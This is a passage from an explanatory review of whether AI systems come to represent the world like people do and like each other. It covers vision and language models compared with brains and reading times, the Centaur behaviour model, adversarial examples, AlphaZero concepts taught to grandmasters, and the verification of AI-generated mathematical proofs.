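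Other measures give a different result. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared displacements between items and found almost no similarity between untrained networks. At least on that measure, the networks' design alone doesn't make their representations similar.

Shared training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Language models train on overlapping collections of web text, which could help explain why their representations agree so closely. Vision networks and language models have few or no training files in common, but people tend to photograph the same things they write about. The displacement paper acknowledges that separating the effects of shared data from those of the shared structure of the world is still an open question, and that fully independent training data is unattainable at the scale of current models.

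Training methods matter too. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks to reproduce their inputs. Without a penalty on large weights, the two networks' distances matched in none of 500 pairs, even in the limit of unlimited data. With the penalty, which is common in practice, they matched reliably once each network had seen about 4,000 examples. Convergence could therefore reflect engineers' shared training choices as well as the data. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small networks that recognised handwritten digits equally well kept internal differences from their earlier training, even after 50,000 further updates. But recognising digits is one narrow task, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only from systems that perform many tasks.

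A better test would vary the world, the data and the design separately. Researchers could build two simulated worlds with the same objects but different rules about which objects occur together and what causes what. Separate explorers would collect data in each world, one with a camera and another with sonar, for example, and choose for themselves where to go. Researchers would then train networks of several designs from scratch on many tasks and compare them on the same objects. The three explanations predict different patterns of agreement:

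| Networks compared | World | Shared data | Shared design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same world, different explorers and designs | High | Low | Low |
| Same world and explorer, different designs | High | High | Low |
| Different worlds and explorers, same design | Low | Low | High |

All three causes may contribute, so researchers would have to compare how much each one does. They would also need shuffled and untrained baselines, several neighbourhood sizes, and different training methods. If the world forces the networks to converge, the convergence should grow as they become larger and learn more tasks, and it should appear in broad categories and in the fine details that both sensors can detect. Because the researchers would know the rules of the simulated worlds, they could also check whether the networks had learned those rules or only shared mistakes.

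A positive result would show that the structure of a world can make independent networks converge, but not that this is why models trained on the internet resemble one another. To test that explanation, researchers would need to train large models on data that people hadn't selected, such as recordings from instruments that move and sample at random, and compare them with models trained on human text and photographs.

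## Whether AI systems become more or less like people as they improve

Comparing models with people avoids some of the problems of comparing models with one another, because AI developers didn't design the human brain or choose what it learns from. Researchers can also use the comparison to test whether systems with more data and computation become less like people, as Griffiths's account predicts, or more like them, as Huh and colleagues expect.

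Once a system does better than people, its performance can no longer fully resemble theirs. Suppose people name 90 out of 100 pictures correctly. A network that names 70 correctly can match people's successes and failures on at most 80 pictures, the 70 that both get right and the 10 that both get wrong. A network that names 90 correctly could match them on all 100. A network that names all 100 correctly matches them on only 90, because it no longer makes the human mistakes. This arithmetic applies only to performance, and the system's methods could become less human sooner, later or not at all.

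### Object recognition in networks and monkeys

Just over a decade ago, Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects respond to pictures similarly to neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a brain region important for recognising objects. For several years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted these neurons' responses better. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that this trend has reversed.

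To measure the fit, researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network. For each layer, they look for weighted sums of its units that reproduce the activity of the monkey's neurons on some of the pictures, then use the best layer to predict the activity on new pictures. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, the best fit rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, until accuracy reached about 70%. At that point the best models explained about half the variance in the neurons' activity. Among more accurate networks, the best fit was lower.

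Brain-Score accepts models from anyone, often with little information about how they were made, so Linsley and colleagues repeated the test with several hundred networks from a public library. They used recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of the same pictures. They took human accuracy from a year-long study in which five people labelled most of a large ImageNet test set. Of the networks, 111 matched human accuracy and four, all from a family called EVA, exceeded it. Yet EVA-02, released in 2023, fitted the neural recordings no better than MobileNetV3, a small 2019 network for mobile phones.

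Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data were associated with a better fit. Among the more accurate ones, Linsley and colleagues found that no design choice they examined, including size, number of layers, architecture and training data, explained the differences in fit. The decline is therefore hard to attribute to any one feature of modern networks.

Linsley and colleagues suspect that the accurate networks use different parts of a picture than people do. To find out which parts people use, they made an online game called ClickMe, in which players help a virtual student recognise an object by highlighting the parts that identify it. Different players highlighted much the same parts. The researchers made a comparable map for each network by calculating how much its decision would change if each pixel changed slightly. A network trained to resist deliberately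 misleading pictures came closest to people, capturing about half the variance in their maps. The match fell steeply among more accurate networks, which relied more on features such as background textures and watermarks.

These maps are only a rough guide to method. Players highlight what they believe is important, which may differ from what their visual systems use, and a pixel-by-pixel map can miss features that depend on many pixels at once. Linsley and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found the opposite trend, with more accurate networks making errors in more humanlike patterns. A network's mistakes could therefore become more humanlike while its fit to neurons gets worse.

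The decline is reversible. In a training method called Harmonization, a network learns to name objects and is also penalised when its map of which parts of a picture matter differs from the human one. Networks trained this way predicted the activity of the monkey neurons better and responded more like people to misleading pictures. A network can therefore be highly accurate without using features unfamiliar to people, but ordinary training doesn't penalise it for using them.

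### Teaching networks which things belong together

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) studied how people and networks group objects. People looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. If the pictures showed a lizard, a dog and a fern, most people would presumably pick the fern. A network might pick the dog, because ordinary image classifiers often group lizards with plants of similar colour and texture.

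When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the networks agreed with the majority of people between 36% and 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They did much better when two pictures came from one familiar category and the third from another, with some matching the human choice more than 90% of the time. The networks had learned the categories that their training rewarded, but had learned much less about how those categories relate to one another.

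Collecting enough human judgements to retrain a large network would be expensive, so Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one network to reproduce an existing set of human choices and used it to label a much larger number of picture triplets. They then trained other networks on those labels, which raised the networks' agreement with people on broad categories to between 66% and 69%. The networks could exceed the 62% reliability among participants because the target was the majority's choice, and individuals often disagree with the majority.

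The retrained networks also tended to be less certain where people were slower to answer. On broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response time rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

Becoming more like people also made the networks more capable. Their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had to learn each category from a single labelled picture. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people find easier.

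General ability alone didn't produce the same agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model that handles both pictures and text, did about as well as the better vision networks had before they were retrained, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones. The retrained networks also became more similar to one another, so some of the convergence between AI models could come from training them to match the same people rather than from the structure of the world.

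### Better at predicting text, worse at predicting readers

People usually read a word faster if the text before it makes the word likely. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | preceding text)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Language models already calculate these probabilities, so researchers can check whether words with high surprisal for a model also slow people down.

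Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested how well surprisal from 17 models helped predict human reading times. The models came from three families and had 124 million to 66 billion weights. One set of reading times came from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of a story, and the other came from cameras that tracked the eyes of ten people as they read newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler first predicted the times from simple facts such as a word's length and its position in the sentence, then added surprisal from each model and measured how much the prediction improved. In every family, the improvement shrank as the models got larger.

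The larger models made their worst errors on nouns and adjectives, including names, which people took longer to read than the models' surprisal would suggest. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", where the next word is "Tupelo". Suppose a reader who doesn't know this gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/1,024 and a language model gives it 1/2. The word's surprisal is then 10 bits for the reader and 1 bit for the model, so the model's surprisal predicts far too little slowing.

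Oh and Linzen call such predictions superhuman and attribute them to two kinds of memory. One is long-term memory of the training text. A child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, far fewer than a large model, which can also retain a passage after seeing it only a few times. Training a model on some biology or physics textbooks made it better at predicting how experts in those subjects read, but training it on too many made it worse.

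Language models also have better short-term memory of the current text than people do. When a passage repeats, a model may give each repeated word a probability close to 1, but people speed up much less when they reread it than they would if they remembered it word for word. Models also predict only mild trouble with sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. Readers often have to start again, perhaps because they can't keep several interpretations in mind as a model can.

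Oh and Linzen suggest making models read more like people by training them on about as much text as a child encounters and weakening their access to earlier words. They also suggest making models forget facts that most readers don't know, and rewarding them for giving some probability to words similar in meaning to the right one, such as other cities when the right word is a city. In several studies, limiting access to earlier words made models better at predicting reading times. Oh and Linzen also cite an exception, where a humanlike fleeting memory helped a model learn language but made it worse at predicting reading times. They describe the existing evidence as preliminary and propose experiments that ask readers what they know and also time their reading.

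*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) offers a different explanation. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word by counting how often it follows the one or few words just before it. A bigram model uses only one preceding word, so it can use the fact that "coffee" often follows "strong" but nothing earlier in the sentence. Michaelov and Levy argue that the eyes move on too quickly for readers to use much more than the last few words. People usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word, and the brain has to plan the next eye movement before it has fully combined the earlier words into a meaning.

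Researchers calculated surprisal from word counts in six collections of text, the largest with trillions of words. The frequency of single words and pairs correlated with reading times better than the frequency of longer sequences did. They then followed several families of language models through training and found that a model's fit to reading times rose and fell almost exactly in step with its resemblance to a bigram model. For one family, the correlation was 0.99 on one set of eye-movement data and 0.97 on another.

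Earlier work on that family had found the best fit after about two billion tokens of training. That is at least twenty times as much text as Oh and Linzen's figure for a 12-year-old, but a tiny fraction of what large models now receive. Anything else that peaks at the same point in training would show a similar correlation, so the close match doesn't prove that readers use bigrams. A model that resembles a bigram model also has learned fewer facts and makes less use of earlier text, so Oh and Linzen's explanation predicts much the same pattern. The direct counts are better evidence for quick, shallow prediction because they don't involve a neural network.

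Michaelov and Levy note that more powerful language models better predict other signs of language processing, including the N400, an electrical response in the brain roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears, and they don't claim that readers rely on word pairs for everything. A stronger model can therefore seem more or less human depending on which part of reading researchers measure.

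### Brain responses to language

*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the brain and language models carry out the steps of processing a word in the same order. Three people each listened to ten hours of audiobooks while sensors recorded the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity. For each layer of a model, Raugel and colleagues found the moment when the brain signals best predicted the layer's state. Deeper layers matched later moments, and the correlation between depth and time averaged 0.99 across nine models.

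This order became clearer as models grew. Among eight models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 for the smallest, with 14 million weights, to 0.96 for the largest, with 12 billion, though it levelled off among the biggest models. It also rose when a model received more of the preceding text, from 0.19 with none to 0.93 with a thousand words, with most of the gain in the first 50 words. Untrained models did not show this order.

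A larger model usually represents each word with more numbers, which can help it predict brain activity even if it hasn't learned anything more about language. Most studies make these predictions from a weighted sum of the model's numbers, and having more numbers makes it easier for the sum to match the data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used fMRI, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. Several found that larger models predicted brain activity better. The review also describes a control experiment in which Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones that had the same design and used as many numbers per word. After they removed what the untrained models could already predict, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

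López-Cardona and colleagues still conclude that the fit tends to increase with size and ability. The control weakens that conclusion for studies that didn't correct for vector size. It weakens the findings of Raugel and colleagues less, because they reduced every layer to 50 numbers before comparing models, but their evidence comes from only three listeners. A shared order is also a loose form of resemblance, since two systems could both start with individual words and gradually combine them, but in different ways.

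*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) compares how well language models with 1 to 14 billion weights predict brain activity, using scans of nine people who listened to stories. Models with about 3 billion weights did as well as much larger ones, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. The researchers then compressed the models by storing their weights less precisely or deleting the smallest ones. This damaged the models' handling of grammar and of links between sentences, but usually barely changed how well they predicted brain activity. A model can therefore predict brain activity well even after losing abilities that would matter to anyone using it.

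In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained language models to keep predicting text while making their internal states useless for predicting the brain scans of people who had read the same text. Comparison models received the same training with the scans in shuffled order, so that it removed nothing specific to the brain's response. The two groups remained about equally good at predicting text, but the models trained on the correctly ordered scans did worse on a set of more than 200 language tests, especially those on meaning and sentence structure.

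The effect was significant for two of the three types of model. For the third, GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on one set of scans and was inconsistent on the other. Models trained to predict brain activity also improved on the language tests, which supports the main result.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model must align with the brain to do well with language. A more cautious interpretation is that brains and models both need certain information, such as who did what to whom, and that the training removed some of it. Losing that information would harm any system, even one that otherwise worked nothing like a brain. This interpretation would also fit the results of Oota and colleagues, because compression might damage knowledge that brain scans are too coarse to detect.

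### Predicting choices with Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) trained a language model directly on human behaviour. They collected more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and described every experiment in words. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The team created their model, Centaur, by training the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to predict what each person chose. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only an added set equal to 0.15% of them.

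Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants in each experiment, whose data they had left out of its training. Centaur gave the choices these people made a typical probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for specialised psychological models, each built for a particular kind of task. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

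Centaur also predicted people's choices better than Llama or the specialised models on two tasks outside its training. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and the other added a third option to a two-option game. Centaur improved on Llama for logical reasoning too, although its training data included no studies of logical reasoning. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play a slot-machine game by itself, it scored about as well as people and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree.

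*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models people's behaviour without proposing a mechanism for how they think, and argues that the same approach would probably fit any data with enough regularity, human or not. In one of Binz and colleagues' tests, which used a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%. This doesn't show that the method works only for minds, because Centaur had trained on people, and a copy of Llama trained on the artificial player's choices might well have shown the opposite pattern.

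*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that comparing outputs can't distinguish a thinking system from an unthinking one when their answers match. It also claims that Centaur's supporters assume functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, without defending it. But even a functionalist could ask for more than matching answers, because different methods can produce the same answer, as they do in multiplication.

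Language models can differ in the same way. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared small models on sentences that people had completed. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92, and both models matched the human completions moderately well. But Pythia built up the probability of a word gradually from layer to layer, while GPT-2 changed it sharply near the end. So at least one of them must reach its answers differently from people, and perhaps both do.

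Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal states predicted human brain activity better after the extra training. This is some evidence that Centaur resembles people in more than its answers, though it has the same weaknesses as other brain comparisons. Centaur's predictions are accurate whether or not it works the way people do, so a psychologist could use them to find patterns in people's choices that existing theories miss, and then look for a mechanism that explains them.

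### Likeness from ability and likeness from training

AI systems become more like people as they improve, as long as they are still learning things that people also know. A vision network that starts to recognise dogs, or a language model that learns which words often occur together, becomes more capable and more like people. Later improvements depend more on things that people lack, such as knowledge of many obscure facts or a perfect memory for the last thousand words. Likeness then falls on measures that are sensitive to those differences, such as reading times, and tends to level off on coarser measures, such as brain scans.

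This turning point can come below the human level. The best fit to monkey neurons came at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, well below what people achieve, so the disappearance of human mistakes can't explain why the fit then declined. The networks had apparently begun to use other methods before they caught up with people. Griffiths's account fits the results on reading better than those on vision, because Oh and Linzen identify specific limits on human knowledge and memory that language models don't have. Nobody has identified a comparable limit that explains the declining fit in vision.

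Training can make AI systems more like people even after gains in ability have stopped doing so, but the effect on performance depends on which human trait it restores. Training networks to group things as people do, such as lizards with other animals, also helps them learn new categories. Making a language model forget facts as people do, such as Elvis Presley's birthplace, makes it better at predicting how people read but worse at predicting text. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to copy human strengths, while models with human limits would mainly interest psychologists.

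## Whether people can understand solutions that machines find

When training doesn't make an AI system more like people, people may still be able to learn from what it does. Some machine solutions may look strange only because nobody had thought of them before. People may be able to verify others without understanding them, as with the 20-move solutions of the Rubik's cube. Anyone can check one by turning the cube, but the moves contain no plan that would help with a different scramble. There might also be solutions that people can neither understand nor verify, and would have to accept on trust. If Deutsch is right that people can understand any idea, they could understand every solution with enough time and help, though perhaps not within a lifetime.

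### Patterns in pictures that people don't see

Someone can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice no difference, but a network that recognised the original gets the altered version wrong. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. They had tended to treat these errors as flaws caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the large number of pixel values in a picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the errors come from real patterns that networks use and people don't perceive.

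A change to a picture that is too small for a person to see can have a large effect on a neural network. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number lies between 0 and 1, and a network adds up half of them and subtracts the other half. Raising every added number by 0.01 and lowering every subtracted number by 0.01 increases the total by about 31. If the numbers varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the totals of different pictures would have a standard deviation of only about 14, so an increase of 31 would be large.

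Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any number that one can calculate from a picture, adjusted so that it averages zero. For a network that separates cats (y = 1) from dogs (y = −1), a feature f is useful if

E[y × f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over all pictures x. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst small change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

The shape of the ears is probably robust, because a change too small to see can't turn a cat's ears into a dog's. The total in the example above could be useful without being robust.

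To find out whether such fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture, such as a dog, they picked a class at random, such as cat.
3. They altered the picture slightly so that the network classified it as a cat, and changed its label to "cat". People still see a dog.
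4. They trained a new network on the altered pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, and training on the original pictures gave 95.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, training on altered pictures gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for training on the originals.

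A critic, Gabriel Goh, found that the alterations also add a little visible information about the new class, which could account for a small part of this accuracy. A second version of the experiment dealt with that objection by assigning the wrong labels according to a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call new dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. Networks trained this way still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet, so they must have learned from patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

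Some adversarial examples seem to be flaws. Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that mislead one network but not others, and a new network couldn't learn to classify well from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds exist. Their explanation works best for alterations that mislead many networks at once. They trained networks of five designs on the altered pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often misled the designs that learned most from those pictures. These networks had apparently converged on patterns that people don't use.

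Later papers disagree about how close these patterns are to anything people could recognise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to humans. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some look meaningless only in isolation, because they are small parts of patterns that people do recognise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial pictures. They did well above chance for most of the pictures, though choosing from a list of labels is much easier than recognising the pattern unaided. The same paper asks whether the patterns might be artifacts of how networks process pictures. Such artifacts can help with prediction without revealing anything about the objects pictured.

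Anyone can repeat the experiment to verify that the patterns carry information, but so far people can't see most of them or explain what about a cat produces them. People could still use such a pattern without understanding it if a program measured it and output a number, much as a spectrometer detects a difference between two yellow lights that look identical.

### Go moves that look aimless

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Its move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

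Moves by strong Go programs can look aimless because the programs maximise their chance of winning, while people judge progress by territory. The player with more territory at the end wins, and the margin doesn't matter. Suppose one move leads to a half-point win in 96 of 100 likely continuations, while another leads to a 20-point win in 90 and a loss in 10. The program chooses the first move, which to a person seems to give away nearly 20 points for nothing. Territory is a subgoal that helps people who can't estimate their chance of winning directly.

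Chess programs can also disregard things that people care about. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, got no penalty for slow wins. A win in a hundred moves counted as much as a win in twenty.

AlphaGo plays unfamiliar moves because it maximises its chance of winning, but a player who knows this still doesn't know why a particular move, such as move 37, raised that chance. To learn from the move, a player needs an idea that also works in other positions.

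### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many of the human chess concepts AlphaZero discovered for itself emerged at about the same stage of training as its knowledge of openings. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked instead for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players don't, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

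Before each move, AlphaZero explores many continuations and prefers one line of play to the others. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's internal states along the preferred line and along worse ones. They then looked for a vector v with

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the state in the preferred line, z⁻ is the state in a worse one, and the dot stands for the inner product. If the two states were (2, 1, 5) and (2, 3, 1), the vector (0, 0, 1) would give 5 and 1, which separates them. Many vectors can do this, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This leaves most entries at zero. They treated each such vector as a possible concept, and collected other positions in which the same vector favoured AlphaZero's preferred line.

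To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on the rest, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

For the novelty filter, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and checked which set's internal states allowed a more accurate reconstruction of each concept vector. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games did better, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The novelty filter measures what appears in human games, so it might let through an idea that players know but rarely get to use.

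All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
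| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the black king. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but using it to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice was new to the grandmaster, who called a plan from the same concept "not natural". The grandmaster's score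 on that concept rose from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and its numbers are small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if one treats the 13 concepts as separate measurements, the rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still probably not due to chance, but it is less certain than the reported error suggests. The new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group tried them without the lessons. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for counterintuitive moves. Teaching some players unrelated AlphaZero solutions would help test this.

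The study is tentative evidence that people can learn some ideas that a machine found first. It can't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the filters removed most of the candidates beforehand. People may also learn to use an idea without being able to explain it. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for a single concept have in common.

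### Checking a proof and understanding it

In chess, a player can learn a machine's idea without proof that it works, whereas in mathematics people can have a proof without learning the idea behind it. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is n². One proof starts from 1 = 1² and shows that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² always gives (n + 1)². Anyone who knows algebra can check this without seeing where the squares come from. Another proof uses dots. Adding an L-shaped border of nine dots to a 4-by-4 square of dots makes a 5-by-5 square. Many people would say the second proof shows why the result is true.

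Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs that a computer checks step by step. If the check succeeds, the formal statement follows from the axioms, even if nobody has read the proof. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a statement written without this in mind may mean something different.

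Long before language models, computers checked arguments that nobody could follow in full. In 1976, a computer checked nearly 2,000 arrangements in the proof that four colours are enough for any map. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that research on how programmers understand code might help with the new AI proofs, because a formal proof is closely related to a program. A program can work perfectly even if its reader doesn't know why its parts are there.

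### What mathematicians said about AI proofs

In 2025, mathematicians were still arguing about whether AI had proved anything new. That October, OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he had missed.

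In February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. In May, Ken Ono of the start-up Axiom told Axios (*AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026) that his company pairs each human-readable proof with a version in Lean. Ono has a commercial interest in this approach, but it does address both understanding and checking, since a person can read one version and a computer can check the other.

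On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from about 4,000 problems, and most took the model about three hours of computing each, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Many mathematicians found the manuscripts hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". According to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, the number theorist Frank Calegari found some outstanding ideas, but also bad writing, poor credit to earlier work and some mistakes.

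If badly written papers contain good ideas, better writing should let people learn them. People had already edited the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory, to make it more readable. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find many further uses for them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that this has already begun with an earlier result, the model's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points.

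However, mathematicians can build on a result without understanding its proof. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had simplified his work. He didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, which was still unverified, according to mosregtoday.ru's *Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ*, a Russian summary of a November Financial Times report.

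### What remains unverified

About 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). For the rest, readers had only the manuscripts, which had not been peer reviewed. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Those 17 are about 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, counting only the problems found so far. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the results.

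Even a successful Lean check can leave the written proof unverified. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, people have a verified solution they don't yet understand, and a paper whose argument the computer hasn't checked.

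OpenAI also claims a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it, so other mathematicians cannot yet study or verify it. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, though the summary of the Financial Times report calls it only a supposed proof. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London described it as largely a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people had created. If so, experts should already know many of the ideas it uses, which would make it easier to learn.

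### Whether any solution is closed for good

None of these cases shows that a solution is permanently beyond people. The proofs are weeks or months old, and mathematicians sometimes need years to review a long paper by a human colleague. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, took many mathematicians decades. They announced it in the 1980s but didn't finish it until about twenty years later. An expert who can't follow a new AI proof may be facing bad writing, great length or an unfamiliar idea, and only the unfamiliar idea has much to do with an alien way of thinking.

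People would also find it hard to recognise a solution they could neither understand nor verify. They might trust it because the machine had usually been right on problems whose answers they could check, as chess players trust a program that beats everyone. But the machine may be less reliable on problems whose answers nobody can check.

An unverified proof can become trustworthy if it is later formalized in Lean, and even a verified proof may need a good explanation before people can understand it. Whether this work gets done depends partly on whether mathematicians still have a reason to spend months on a proof that a machine has finished. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter in September that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts'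 *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford thinks mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, but not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Calegari wants journals to give more weight to ideas and explanation, which would reward people for making machine proofs understandable.

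## Whether the uneven pattern of AI strengths and weaknesses is closing

An AI system that proves theorems few mathematicians can follow may still be worse than a new employee at remembering what a manager said last week. If gaps like this are closing, the uneven pattern is a temporary stage before machines surpass people at nearly everything. If the gaps last, or new ones keep replacing them, people will keep some advantages however strong AI becomes. To tell which is happening, researchers need to measure many abilities repeatedly as the systems change, because a few impressive results or silly mistakes aren't enough evidence.

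### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of human test results by grouping tests that the same people tend to do well or badly on. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points and divided the points among narrower skills. They describe each task with a few examples instead of setting a fixed exam, and anyone can try similar tasks on a system and grade the answers. That makes the test harder to train for, but different graders may give different scores.

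| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
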